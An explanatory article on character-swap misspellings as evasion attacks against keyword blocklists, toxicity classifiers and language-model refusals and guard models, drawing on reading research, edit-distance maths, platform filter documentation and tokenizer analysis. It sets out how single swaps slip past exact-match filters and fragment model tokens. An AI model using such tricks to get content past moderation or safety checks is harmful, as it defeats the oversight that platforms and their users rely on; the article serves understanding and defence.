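# Character-swap attacks on text classifiers and language-model safety filters

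## What a character swap is and what it is used against

A character swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word, so that "stupid" becomes "stuipd". Most people who see the altered word in a sentence still read it as the original. A program that looks for the original may miss it, so people sometimes misspell words on purpose to get a message past an automatic filter. The filter may be a list of banned words, a program trained to score how abusive a comment is, or the safety training of a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot). Character swaps are one kind of evasion attack, which changes an input so that a filter misjudges it but people still understand it.

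An internal swap leaves the first and last letters of the word in place, as in "stuipd" but not "tsupid". Most experiments on filters use internal swaps because the difference matters a lot to human readers.

### How a swap differs from other misspellings

Researchers in this field use terms loosely. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of how language software handles misspelt text, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found no agreed definition of a misspelling and complain that inconsistent terms made relevant papers hard to find. They pass on a division into three kinds of change. A swap turns "nice" into "ncie"; word scrambling permutes all the letters between the first and the last, so that "absolute" becomes "alusobte"; and "character flipping", which most other researchers call substitution, replaces a letter, turning "nice" into "nite".

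Deleting and inserting letters are also ordinary typing errors. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), a study of attacks on text classifiers, allows the attacker four edits: swapping two adjacent internal letters, dropping an internal letter, adding an internal letter, or replacing an internal letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Other attacks replace letters with look-alike characters. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of misspellings people have written online, gives "dem0cr@ts" and "democrāts" as machine-made examples, alongside the swap "demorcats".

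A swap keeps all of a word's letters and its length, while deletions, insertions, substitutions and look-alikes change at least one of these. A program that strips accents and odd symbols therefore leaves "demorcats" unchanged. Scrambling also keeps the letters, but it can move them any distance within the word. In a four-letter word, scrambling the middle letters is the same as swapping them, because there are only two.

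A word has few possible swaps. A word of *n* letters has *n* − 1 adjacent pairs, and leaving out the two pairs that include the first or last letter gives at most *n* − 3 internal swaps. "Beautiful" has nine letters and six internal swaps: "baeutiful", "beuatiful", "beatuiful", "beauitful", "beautfiul" and "beautiufl". Some words have fewer than *n* − 3 because swapping two identical letters, such as the two l's in "hello", changes nothing.

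| Change to "beautiful", first and last letters fixed | Example | Different results |
|---|---|---|
| One swap | beuatiful | 6 |
| One deletion | beatiful | 7 |
| One substitution (a–z) | beauriful | 175 |
| One insertion (a–z) | beauxtiful | 201 |
| Any scramble of the inner letters | bfuatieul | 2,519 |

The counts rise a little without the rule about outer letters. For a word of *n* letters, *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, an essay built around a short program, gives *n* deletions, *n* − 1 swaps, 26*n* substitutions and 26(*n* + 1) insertions, including a few duplicates. For "beautiful", the counts are 9, 8, 234 and 260.

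An attacker limited to internal swaps has few options within any one word, and none in a three-letter word, but the options multiply across a whole text. Five nine-letter words, each left alone or given one internal swap, can appear in 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations.

### Three targets, and what each attack needs

A keyword filter blocks text that contains a listed word or pattern. To get past it, an attacker has to alter the word so that it no longer matches but the human recipient still recognises it. The attacker needs no knowledge of the filter beyond a fair guess at what is on the list.

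A toxicity classifier is a model trained on human-labelled examples to score how abusive a text is. One widely used collection of online comments has labels for toxic and obscene language, threats, insults and identity hate. The model receives a text as a series of tokens, which may be words, word pieces, characters or bytes. A swap can change the tokens in the word it alters, but the other words in the comment still count towards the score. The attacker therefore has to alter enough of the words that raise the score to bring it below the site's threshold, while keeping the comment understandable to human readers.

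Refusal, a language model's own trained decision not to answer a request, is harder to evade because the same model both filters the request and interprets it. The model must understand the misspelt words well enough to give a useful answer, but the words must not trigger a refusal. If the swaps are too light, the model refuses as usual, and if they are too heavy, it answers some other question or gives no answer. Many services also run a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. When a guard model checks the prompts, the attacker needs it to label the misspelt request as safe and the language model to interpret the request correctly.

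The trick is familiar from junk email. Sperduti and Moreo mention spam written in garbled words or with look-alike characters in place of letters, and they name spam filters and content moderation as the systems that deliberate misspelling is meant to evade. Researchers long paid little attention to such misspelling. According to Sperduti and Moreo's survey, research on misspellings before about 2010 mostly dealt with correcting typing errors and the errors scanners make when converting printed pages to text. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, a catalogue of character-level attacks, point out that a spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail but has no particular reason to make ordinary mail look like spam. Much the same is true of someone posting insults, who wants them to pass as harmless but has little use for getting harmless posts flagged.

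Researchers disagree about whether real users would use swaps. Eger and Benz think they would, because anyone can mistype a name, whereas replacing words with well-chosen synonyms takes knowledge of the model or many queries to it. Their example, "Hilter" for "Hitler", is an internal swap. *CRYPTEXT* argues that swaps and similar edits are limited to laboratory attacks because researchers derived them from the known weaknesses of models and never from observing what people write.

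A laboratory attack rate doesn't measure how often anyone tries the attack, so the objection is fair about frequency. But people also make swaps by accident in ordinary writing. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of attacks that alter words or characters, lists "acheive", which swaps two letters inside "achieve", among common human misspellings. The survey also notes that such errors might appeal to an attacker because the text just looks badly written, which gives a person who sees it no special reason to be suspicious.

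### Why people can read swapped words

All of these attacks, with the partial exception of those on refusals, depend on a human reader being able to understand the misspelled text. The popular account of this ability comes from a paragraph of jumbled text that spread across the internet in September 2003. According to the paragraph, research at Cambridge University had shown that the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are right. Matt Davis, who studied language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research there and wrote a long correction.

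The likely origin was Rawlinson's (1976) doctoral thesis at Nottingham, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*. He ran about sixteen experiments, many with several variants, in which adults and children read text with some letters randomised or replaced by x's. He concluded that readers identify the middle letters of a word largely without regard to position, and that larger units matter only at the beginnings and endings. On his account, the brain uses the middle letters as a sample and can recognise the word if enough of them are right, even in the wrong places. The thesis remained unpublished, and he reported that reviewers rejected the papers he drew from it.

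Later experiments separate the identity of letters from their order. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* used three versions of each target word, such as the correct "monkey", a swapped "mnokey", and "mrekey", in which other letters replace the second and third. A swapped non-word calls up the original word better than one with substituted letters does, which psychologists call the transposed-letter effect. The effect appears even when the reader has no time to puzzle the word out. Davis describes an experiment by Perea and Lupker in which participants had to recognise a word after a string of letters appeared for 50 milliseconds, masked so that they could not consciously see it. They responded to "usher" faster after "uhser" than after "ushre". Swapped words also activate meanings, so "jugde" speeds the response to "court".

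One explanation is that readers encode a word as a set of ordered letter pairs instead of as letters in numbered slots. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes one such model, SERIOL, in which "dog" becomes the pairs DO, OG and DG. A seven-letter word such as "problem" has 21 pairs. Swapping its second and third letters reverses one pair and leaves the other 20 in order, whereas replacing a single letter destroys six. The model gives more weight to letters that are close together, so the swap disrupts more than 1/21 of the encoding. Researchers still disagree about which theory of this kind is right, and not all of the theories predict that outer letters matter as much as they do.

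Transposed letters slow human readers, by an amount that depends on where in the word the swap falls. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (2006), Rayner, White and colleagues tracked the eye movements of thirty students reading eighty sentences. About 40% of the words contained transposed letters. The students read ordinary text at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 with internal swaps ("probelm"), 189 with swaps at the end ("problme") and 163 with swaps at the beginning ("rpoblem"). Those are losses of 11%, 26% and 36%, although the paper gives the first as 12%. Swaps in every word would probably have slowed reading more, as the researchers note.

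Replacing letters slows readers far more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing internal letters with similar-looking ones doubled reading time, and replacing them with dissimilar ones ("prkylem") tripled it. By the speeds above, an internal swap adds about 12%. The two experiments differed in design, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion. An attacker who needs people to read the text can therefore swap internal letters without slowing readers much.

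The outer letters matter more to readers partly because they are easier to see. An inner letter is harder to pick out because it has neighbours on both sides, while an outer letter has a space on one side. Warrington and colleagues report that when other experimenters filled the spaces between words with "#" signs, the last letter lost its advantage over the inner letters but the first letter kept it. The beginning of a word seems to help readers in another way too, perhaps by narrowing the set of words they consider.

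Letter swaps can slow readers down without reducing their understanding. Warrington and colleagues tested twenty younger and twenty older adults on sentences in which every word of five or more letters had a swap. Participants answered 94% of comprehension questions correctly on average, with no reliable difference between normal and swapped text. They then reread the sentences and circled any word they did not understand. Of the forty participants, 31 circled no swapped words and nobody circled more than two. The researchers had also mixed in random strings, such as "eoynam", and participants circled about nine in ten of these.

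By contrast, half of Rayner's students said they had not understood a few words. Warrington's participants saw each sentence twice, which may explain some of the difference. They also knew beforehand that letters might be mixed up, unlike a person scrolling through comments, and the researchers had excluded any swap that produced another real word.

That exclusion removed one of the hard cases, swaps that turn one real word into another. When "calm" becomes "clam" or "salt" becomes "slat", the reader sees no misspelling to repair. Swaps across the boundary between the parts of a compound word are also harder to read. Rayner and colleagues give "susnhine" as harder than "sunhsine". Davis adds that the famous paragraph was easy to read for reasons it did not mention: its short grammatical words were intact or nearly so, many of its transpositions involved adjacent letters, the jumbled words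 often kept their sound, and the content was predictable. He applied the same supposed rule, keeping the first and last letters fixed and moving the rest, to three news sentences. Some of the results are very hard to decipher, with "magltheuansr" standing for "manslaughter". Evidence that people read single swaps easily therefore does not show that they can easily read heavily scrambled text.

The number of words altered also matters. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, built a test named AdvRACE from an existing set of multiple-choice questions about short passages. They first tried internal swaps in every word, but people sometimes had trouble with the result too. In the final version, they swapped letters only in words of four or more letters that were likely to matter for the answer, namely the question's content words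 and any passage words that also appeared in the question or answer options. This altered 7.1% of the words.

Paid annotators then answered fifty questions from the swapped set and fifty from the original. They judged every swapped question answerable and got 94.0% right, against 100% on the original text. Si and colleagues attributed the wrong answers to ordinary misreadings unrelated to the swaps. That is their own judgement, but the gap is three answers out of fifty and could easily be chance. The four language models they tested on the full set of 4,934 questions lost between 13.0 and 19.7 percentage points.

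## Why one swap defeats a keyword filter

A keyword filter checks whether each word in a text exactly matches an entry in a list. Most filters tidy the text first so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. A typical one puts everything in lower case, replaces unusual forms of characters with standard ones, splits the text into words and drops the punctuation. Some also reduce each word to its stem by removing endings such as "-s" or "-ed", so that one entry covers "cheat", "cheats" and "cheated".

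Suppose a gaming forum bans the word "cheat", and two people post the messages "CHEATS!" and "CHAETS!".

| Step | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case | cheats! | chaets! |
| Standardise characters | cheats! | chaets! |
| Split into words, drop punctuation | cheats | chaets |
| Stem | cheat | chaet |
| Look up | on the list, blocked | not on the list, posted |

None of these steps changes the order of the letters. The second step, Unicode normalisation, helps against other tricks. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several codes for what a person would call one letter. Normalisation can turn a full-width "ｃ" into an ordinary "c". But "chaets" contains only ordinary letters, so normalisation leaves it unchanged.

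The lookup can't detect a near miss either. Programs usually store the list in a hash table, which computes a number from each word and uses it to find where that word would be stored. "Cheat" and "chaet" get unrelated numbers, so the numbers don't show that the words are similar.

*Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, part of the manual for Amazon's cloud service AWS, describes a word filter that checks the prompts and responses of language models for exact matches. Microsoft offers block lists for the models it hosts, and the customer marks each entry as an exact match or a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of characters. *Denied words*, a manual page for a chatbot builder, describes a filter that ignores case and punctuation. An entry for "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography", and by those rules it also misses "crpyto".

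The chat platform Discord also looks for exact matches by default, but moderators can add an asterisk to a keyword to match part of a longer word. In Discord's announcement of the tool, *Meet Your Newest Community Moderator*, "\*press\*" catches "espresso". An asterisk allows extra letters around the fragment, but the fragment itself has to be intact. Of the five internal swaps in "cheaters", "cheat\*" catches only "cheatres", because the other four, such as "chaeters", break up the fragment. Phrases are even easier to evade, because Discord blocks a listed phrase only if it appears exactly, so a swap in any one of its words is enough.

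YouTube may be an exception. According to YouTube's *Learn about comment settings*, the site may hold back comments "containing or closely matching" a channel's blocked words. The page doesn't define "closely matching."

### Measuring how close two words are

To catch "chaet", a filter needs to measure how close two words are, usually by edit distance. Vladimir Levenshtein proposed the standard version in 1965. Elastic's *Fuzziness*, from an old manual for the search engine Elasticsearch, explains that this version counts substitutions, insertions and deletions of single characters. The Levenshtein distance between two words is the smallest number of these edits that turns one into the other.

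A program works it out by filling in a table. Write D(*i*, *j*) for the distance between the first *i* letters of one word and the first *j* letters of the other. If either beginning is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise it is the smallest of these three numbers:

- D(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, for deleting a letter
- D(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, for inserting a letter
- D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1), plus 1 if letter *i* of the first word differs from letter *j* of the second

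For "cheat" and "chaet" the table comes out as follows.

| | (empty) | c | ch | cha | chae | chaet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **c** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **ch** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **che** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **chea** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **cheat** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right-hand cell gives a distance of 2. One way to get there is to replace the "e" with "a" and the "a" with "e". Another is to delete the "e" and put it back after the "a".

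Swapping two different letters in any word produces a string at Levenshtein distance 2 from the original. The swap leaves the length unchanged, so a single insertion or deletion can't produce it. A single substitution can't either, because it changes only one position and the swap changes two.

Damerau–Levenshtein distance adds swaps as a fourth kind of edit. Frederick Damerau reported in 1964 that more than 80% of the spelling errors he examined came from a single edit of one of the four kinds. When filling in the table, the program can now also use D(*i* − 2, *j* − 2) + 1 whenever the last two letters of one beginning are the last two of the other in reverse order, as in "chea" and "chae". The cell two rows up and two columns to the left compares "ch" with "ch" and holds 0, so the distance between "chea" and "chae" falls from 2 to 1. The final "t" matches, so the distance between "cheat"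 and "chaet" is also 1.

Many programs use a restricted version that never edits the same part of a word twice. It also counts a single swap as one edit, but the two versions differ if someone swaps two letters and then inserts another between them. For example, "chaxet" is two edits from "cheat" in the full version and three in the restricted one.

Whether a filter catches swaps depends on which edit distance it uses. A filter that tolerates one plain Levenshtein edit will catch "chet" (a missing letter) and "cheeat" (an extra letter), but not any swap of "cheat". An operator could easily end up with such a filter by accident, because search software hasn't always counted a swap as one edit. In an older version of Elasticsearch, the option for swaps was off by default. A later manual page from Elastic includes swaps among the edits, with the example of "act" and "cat".

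### What a wider tolerance costs

Matching "act" with "cat" is useful in a catalogue search, where people mistype words, but a moderator who bans one of them probably doesn't want to block the other. The following shows how a ban on "cheat" works under five different rules.

| What the filter blocks | "chaet" | Some ordinary words also blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | missed | none |
| Anything within one Levenshtein edit | missed | chat, heat, cheap, wheat |
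| Anything within two Levenshtein edits | caught | the above, and that, what, great, heart |
| Anything within one Damerau–Levenshtein edit | caught | chat, heat, cheap, wheat |
| The word itself or one swap of it | caught | none |

Raising the plain Levenshtein tolerance to two edits catches the swap, but it also blocks "that" and "what", which makes a forum unusable. Allowing one Damerau–Levenshtein edit is better, but it still blocks "chat", a word that a gaming forum needs. If swaps are the only concern, the filter should match only the keyword and its swapped forms.

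Even that rule fails when a swap turns one real word into another. Banning "trial" would also block "trail", and banning "form" would block "from", one of the most common words in English. Other pairs are "diary" and "dairy", "united" and "untied", and "sacred" and "scared". A moderator can exempt the harmless word, and Discord accepts up to 100 exemptions in a custom keyword rule. But anyone can then write the exempt word in place of the banned one and rely on context to make the meaning clear.

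Allowing near matches causes the most false positives for short words. A filter that blocks anything within one edit of "cat" also blocks "hat", "cut", "car", "coat" and "at", but no ordinary English word is within one edit of "beautiful". This is because real words make up a much larger share of short strings than of long ones. If a dictionary has 1,000 three-letter words, about one in 18 of the 17,576 (26³) possible three-letter strings is a word. Even if it has 50,000 nine-letter words, only about one in 100 million of the 5.4 trillion possible nine-letter strings is a word. Real words resemble one another more than random strings do, so these figures understate the collisions among long words, but the gap is still very large.

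Requiring the first letter to match removes some false alarms without letting through any more internal swaps, which leave the first letter unchanged. With that rule, a one-edit tolerance on "cheat" no longer blocks "heat" or "wheat", although it still blocks "chat" and "cheap". Elasticsearch has a setting of this kind, mainly to reduce the number of words it has to examine. It also limits the tolerance to two edits for speed, because larger distances take far more computation, according to Elastic's guide to fuzzy searches.

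False alarms put people off filters even when the filters match only exact spellings. Between October 2020 and April 2021, ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, interviewed 19 people who make videos and other online content. Three used no word filters because they feared losing too many harmless comments. One YouTuber with more than 100,000 followers looked through the comments held for review and found people "talking about normal stuff". ADL describes the filters on the major platforms as little more than a text box for phrases. If those filters had also matched loose misspellings of each phrase, they would have caught even more harmless comments.

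### Listing the variants in advance

A moderator can get much the same effect as approximate matching by adding the misspellings to the list. Elasticsearch's fuzzy search does roughly this, generating the variations of the search term within the permitted edit distance and looking for exact matches to each.

A keyword list that only has to cover swaps stays short. A six-letter word has at most five swaps, three of which leave the first and last letters in place, so 1,000 such words and all their swaps take up no more than 6,000 entries. AWS allows 10,000 entries in its custom filter, and Microsoft allows 10,000 in each list. Discord allows 1,000 per rule, which is enough for 166 six-letter words and their swaps. If a word has six different letters, one or two swaps can produce only 19 misspellings. A program can also cover every rearrangement of a word with a single entry by putting each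 word's letters in a standard order before comparing.

Regular expressions also save space. The pattern `c[hea]{3}t` matches a "c", then any three letters from the set h, e and a, then a "t". That covers "cheat" and both of its internal swaps, "cehat" and "chaet", along with some nonsense such as "chhht". The equivalent pattern for "trial", `t[ria]{3}l`, also matches "trail". Discord recommends regular expressions against people who misspell words on purpose, but warns that a badly written one could block acceptable messages from everybody. Its help page lists a limit of ten expressions of 75 characters each, though its developer manual gives the character limit as 260. At 75 characters, each expression can hold about six patterns as long as the one for "cheat".

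People who run these filters seem to add variants by hand as they come across them. One creator ADL interviewed shared a YouTube list of more than 100 phrases, including some alternative spellings. It is unclear whether YouTube already blocked close matches at the time. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), an interview study of online hate against disabled people, one participant said she constantly updated her filters with variations of an abusive phrase and found the work laborious.

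Software could take over much of this work. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), a study of tools that let people build their own filters, describes a rule system that can generate regular expressions for some kinds of spelling variant. It can also add a noun's plural or a verb's tenses, which serves the same purpose as stemming but expands the word instead of reducing it to its stem. The researchers hid the regular expressions because they thought ordinary users would find them too difficult.

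The documentation describes what the tools can do, and the interviews cover only a few users, so neither shows how many blocklists in use already include swaps. Ready-made lists may well include some. Discord keeps the contents of its own lists secret to make them harder to get around.

Listing every variant becomes impractical once an attacker mixes swaps with other edits. By the formulas in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, a six-letter word has 349 possible single edits, only five of them swaps. Making a second edit to each result gives about 131,000 combinations. Many produce the same string, but tens of thousands of different strings remain, so one of Microsoft's lists couldn't hold the variants of even a single word. Nearly all of them are nonsense that nobody would type, and the moderator can't know which few will turn up.

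The sender can quickly find out which spellings work. Discord shows a private notice to anyone whose message it blocks, so a person whose "chaet" is blocked can immediately try "chaett". In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) found that Roblox users tried alternative spellings, among other methods, after the platform's filter had caught them.

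## What a swap does to the tokens a model reads

A trained classifier calculates with numbers rather than comparing words with a list. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and gives each one an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the ID to look up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training has adjusted. If "stupid" is a token, its vector comes to reflect how people use the word, including how often it appears in comments that annotators marked as insults.

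The ID numbers carry no information about spelling. "Stupid" might be number 8,412 and "stuipd", if it had a number, might be 30,077. A swap therefore makes the model look up different vectors, and the tokenizer determines which ones. The swap normally changes only the altered word's tokens, because most tokenizers don't create tokens that run across a space.

### Word lists

Many older models treat whole words as tokens. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, put the usual vocabulary of translation models at 30,000 to 50,000 words. A simple word-level model replaces any word outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so "you are stuipd" becomes "you are [unknown]". The same happens to "sutpid", "stpuid" and any surname that isn't in the vocabulary. The vector for the unknown token reflects all the rare words in the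 training text, most of them harmless names and technical terms, so it is poor evidence of an insult.

A common misspelling can have its own token in the vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), which compares fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers, gives the example of "teh", which is "the" with its last two letters swapped. A tokenizer built from web pages is more likely to have a token for "teh" than one built from carefully edited text. If it does, the model can learn what "teh" means as it would for any other word.

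If the swap produces another real word, the model looks up that word's vector, so "trail" gets the vector for a path even if the writer meant "trial". Altıntaş and colleagues saw the same problem with a substitution. When they changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of the fourteen models got the question wrong, although both words were in the vocabulary.

### Byte-pair encoding

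Most current language models split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, usually by byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich and colleagues adapted from data compression. The method starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a training text and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this for a set number of merges, 59,500 in one of their vocabularies.

Suppose the training text contains "low" five times, "lower" four times and "her" twice. The first four merges are as follows.

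| Merge | Times the pair occurs | Next most frequent pair |
|---|---|---|
| l + o | 9 | o + w, 9 |
| lo + w | 9 | e + r, 6 |
| e + r | 6 | low + e, 4 |
| low + er | 4 | h + er, 2 |

The first row is a tie, broken here by taking the pair that comes first in the word. To tokenize a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. Here is what happens to "lower" and its two internal swaps.

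| Merge | lower | lwoer | loewr |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | l, o, w, e, r | l, w, o, e, r | l, o, e, w, r |
| l + o | lo, w, e, r | l, w, o, e, r | lo, e, w, r |
| lo + w | low, e, r | l, w, o, e, r | lo, e, w, r |
| e + r | low, er | l, w, o, er | lo, e, w, r |
| low + er | lower | l, w, o, er | lo, e, w, r |

Suppose a tokenizer builds "lower" in four merges, joining "l" with "o", "lo" with "w", "e" with "r", and finally "low" with "er". The correct word ends up as one token, but "lwoer" ends up as four ("l", "w", "o" and "er"). The "w" separates the "l" from the "o", so the first merge can't happen. The second merge needs the result of the first, and the fourth needs the result of the second, so one swap blocks three of the four merges. A swap at the end of the word does less damage here, because "lowre" becomes three tokens ("low", "r" and "e").

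*Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that the same misspelling always produces the same pieces because the order of the merges is fixed. A model could therefore learn that "l, w, o, er" means "lower" if the misspelling appeared often enough in its training data.

### WordPiece and the unigram tokenizer

BERT, a Google language model that researchers often turn into a classifier, splits words into tokens with a method called WordPiece. WordPiece takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with whatever remains. If the vocabulary contains "lower", "low", "er" and the single letters, "lower" is one token, but "lwoer" becomes four: "l", "w", "o" and "er". If WordPiece finds no piece that fits at some point in a word, it replaces the whole word with the unknown token. Swapping ordinary English letters won't cause this, because the vocabulary contains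 all of them.

A unigram tokenizer gives every piece a probability and chooses the split whose probabilities have the highest product. Suppose "lower" has a probability of 0.01, "low" 0.02, "er" 0.05, "wo" 0.004 and each single letter 0.02. "lower" scores 0.01 as a single piece and "low, er" scores 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the word stays whole. If the "o" and "w" are swapped to make "lwoer", the split "l, wo, er" scores 0.02 × 0.004 × 0.05 = 0.000004, ten times as much as "l, w, o, er". The tokenizer therefore chooses three pieces, one of which, "wo", doesn't occur in "lower".

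Altıntaş and colleagues show how several real tokenizers handle "doctro", a swap of the last two letters in "doctor".

| Tokenizer taken from | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT (WordPiece) | doctor | doc, tro |
| GPT-2 and GPT-4o (byte-pair encoding) | doctor | doct, ro |
| Llama 3.2 (byte-pair encoding) | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| ByT5 (bytes) | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

Only the ByT5 tokenizer, which splits every word into bytes, keeps the same tokens. The others lose the token for "doctor", though "doc" is a related word.

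### Groups of letters and single letters

Some classifiers build a word's vector by adding up vectors for the short groups of characters in it, known as character n-grams. Facebook's fastText uses groups of three to six characters, counting the marker it adds at each end of the word. It also adds a vector for the whole word if the word is in its vocabulary.

With "<" and ">" marking the start and end of the word, "stupid" contains six three-character groups: "<st", "stu", "tup", "upi", "pid" and "id>". "Stuipd" shares only "<st" and "stu". A word of *n* letters has *n* such groups, and an internal swap breaks four of them, leaving *n* − 4, so longer words keep a larger share. For groups of three to six characters, "stuipd" keeps 3 of the 18 in "stupid", while "beuatiful" keeps 11 of the 30 in "beautiful". The misspelt word also has no whole-word vector.

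These groups preserve less than the letter pairs in the SERIOL model of human reading, which include letters that aren't next to each other.

A model that receives single characters or bytes gets every letter of the misspelt word, with two of them in the wrong order. ByT5, a byte-level model, needs a vocabulary of only 259 tokens, and a swap never produces an unknown one. But such a model has no stored vector for "stupid". It has to recognise the word from its sequence of letters, which the swap changes.

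### Weak and misleading evidence

A simple classifier can illustrate how losing a word's vector affects a score. Suppose it gives each token a weight, adds the weights to a constant of −2, and converts the total *x* to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Its weights are 0.5 for "you", 0 for "are" and 3 for "stupid".

| Text as the classifier receives it | Total | Probability of an insult |
|---|---|---|
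| you, are, stupid | 1.5 | 82% |
| you, are, [unknown] (weight 0.2) | −1.3 | 21% |
| you, are, stu, ip, d (weights 0.1, 0 and 0) | −1.4 | 20% |

The weights and the split are invented, but there is reason to expect something similar from a trained classifier, because "Stu" and "ip" appear in many harmless words and training gives them no strong connection with insults. But real neural networks also combine the vectors of neighbouring tokens and can partly recover a word from its pieces. Large models do this better than small ones.

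Some pieces suggest an unrelated word. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), a tokenizer splits "youneg", a misspelling of "young", into "you" and "neg". *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which becomes "ass" and "sembly". Both misspellings add a letter, but a swap can also produce misleading pieces. A piece like "ass" might lead a toxicity classifier to score a harmless comment higher.

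"Sembly" is also a problem because it is one of the tokens that byte-pair encoding creates only as steps towards longer ones, which almost never appear alone in correctly spelt text. In the example above, "lo" is always followed by "w", so the second merge absorbs every "lo" in the training text. A model trained on this text would never adjust the vector for "lo", but would have to use it to read "loewr". The effect seems modest in practice. When *LiteToken* tested two models on questions with small misspellings, their scores fell by 1.78% and 0.98%, and removing the leftover tokens from the vocabulary reduced the losses to 0.82% and 0.29%.

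Merging a word's letters with inserted characters can harm a model's accuracy much more than splitting the word into single characters. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave language models school maths problems with every character as a separate token. Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model, still answered 93.0% correctly, against 95.6% with normal tokens, although the smallest model they tested fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. They then inserted an "A" after every character and tokenized the text as usual. Qwen3-30B's accuracy dropped to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two. The tokenizer had often merged the "A" with the letters beside it. When the researchers forced it to keep every character separate, accuracy was no longer lower with one insertion than with two.

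### Does fragmentation cause the errors?

The most direct evidence comes from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on comprehension, common-sense and maths questions. Swapping characters in 10% of the words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on the maths questions from 84.5% to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" made the questions longer without breaking up any words, and the model still scored 84.0%.

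The researchers then took 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly and looked for what predicted a wrong answer after swaps or keyboard slips. Fragmentation was the strongest single predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation went with odds of a wrong answer 1.93 times as high, or 2.84 times as high after controlling for the change in the number of tokens. This is a correlation, and badly damaged questions may also be harder for other reasons.

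Their controlled test is less convincing for swaps. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 maths problems in several versions, including one with neutral words added to match the length of the misspelt text.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 69.4% |
| Neutral words added | 66.2% |
| Keyboard slips | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 68.2% |

Swaps fragmented the text as much as keyboard slips did, but they did less harm than the added words. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps don't fit the pattern. The result is also hard to reconcile with their main experiment. There, swaps at the same rate cut the same model's accuracy on maths problems from 69.8% to 42.0%, an effect that the smaller test was meant to explain but barely shows.

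The kind of piece seems to matter too. Zhu and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model 100 maths problems containing typical scanning errors. These errors split words into more pieces than swaps did, but the model got 91% right, against 79% with swaps and 95% on clean text. Their explanation is that scanning errors leave pieces that were common in the model's training data, whereas swaps leave unfamiliar ones. The gap is only twelve answers, but the explanation fits what Zhuo and colleagues found about merged letters.

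Two other experiments changed the vectors themselves. In 100 maths problems with keyboard slips, Zhu and colleagues replaced about three vectors per problem with similar ones from the clean version. Accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean text, so the vectors account for some of the loss. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared ordinary vectors with vectors calculated from a token's bytes and their positions, so that similar spellings get similar vectors. Both versions used the same tokenizer, so they split each typo the same way. Over 110 pairs of prompts, typos changed the predictions less in the version with byte-based vectors. The test was small, but it supports the idea that part of the damage comes from vectors that ignore spelling.

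Character swaps do far more harm in important words than elsewhere. When Zhu and colleagues put swaps in the part of a maths problem that the model needed, accuracy fell by 21.0 percentage points. Swaps in equally long irrelevant passages lowered it by only 2.5 points. An insult usually depends on one or two words, so a few well-placed swaps could matter as much to a toxicity classifier. But these losses are a poor guide to how often a filter would fail, because a maths problem may require every number to be right, while a classifier only has to detect one abusive word.

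### Why smaller pieces can help an attacker

A model with smaller tokens keeps more of a swapped word, but *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* gives a reason to doubt that it copes better when an attacker chooses the misspelling. A word-list model maps nearly every misspelling of a word to the same unknown token, while a character or word-piece model receives a different input for each one. An attacker who finds that "beuatiful" doesn't work on a character or word-piece model can try "beautfiul".

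The paper measures this with sensitivity, the number of different inputs a model receives from a set of altered texts, divided by the number of texts. It defines the measure for a program that corrects spelling before classification, but the same calculation works without one. In a word-list model, the six internal swaps of "beautiful" all become the unknown token, so the sensitivity is 1/6. A character model receives a different input for each swap, so its sensitivity is 1.

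The difference grows with the length of the text. If a text has five nine-letter words, a character model receives a different input for each of the 16,807 combinations of intact and swapped words. A word-list model receives only 2⁵ = 32 different inputs, because each word is either intact or unknown.

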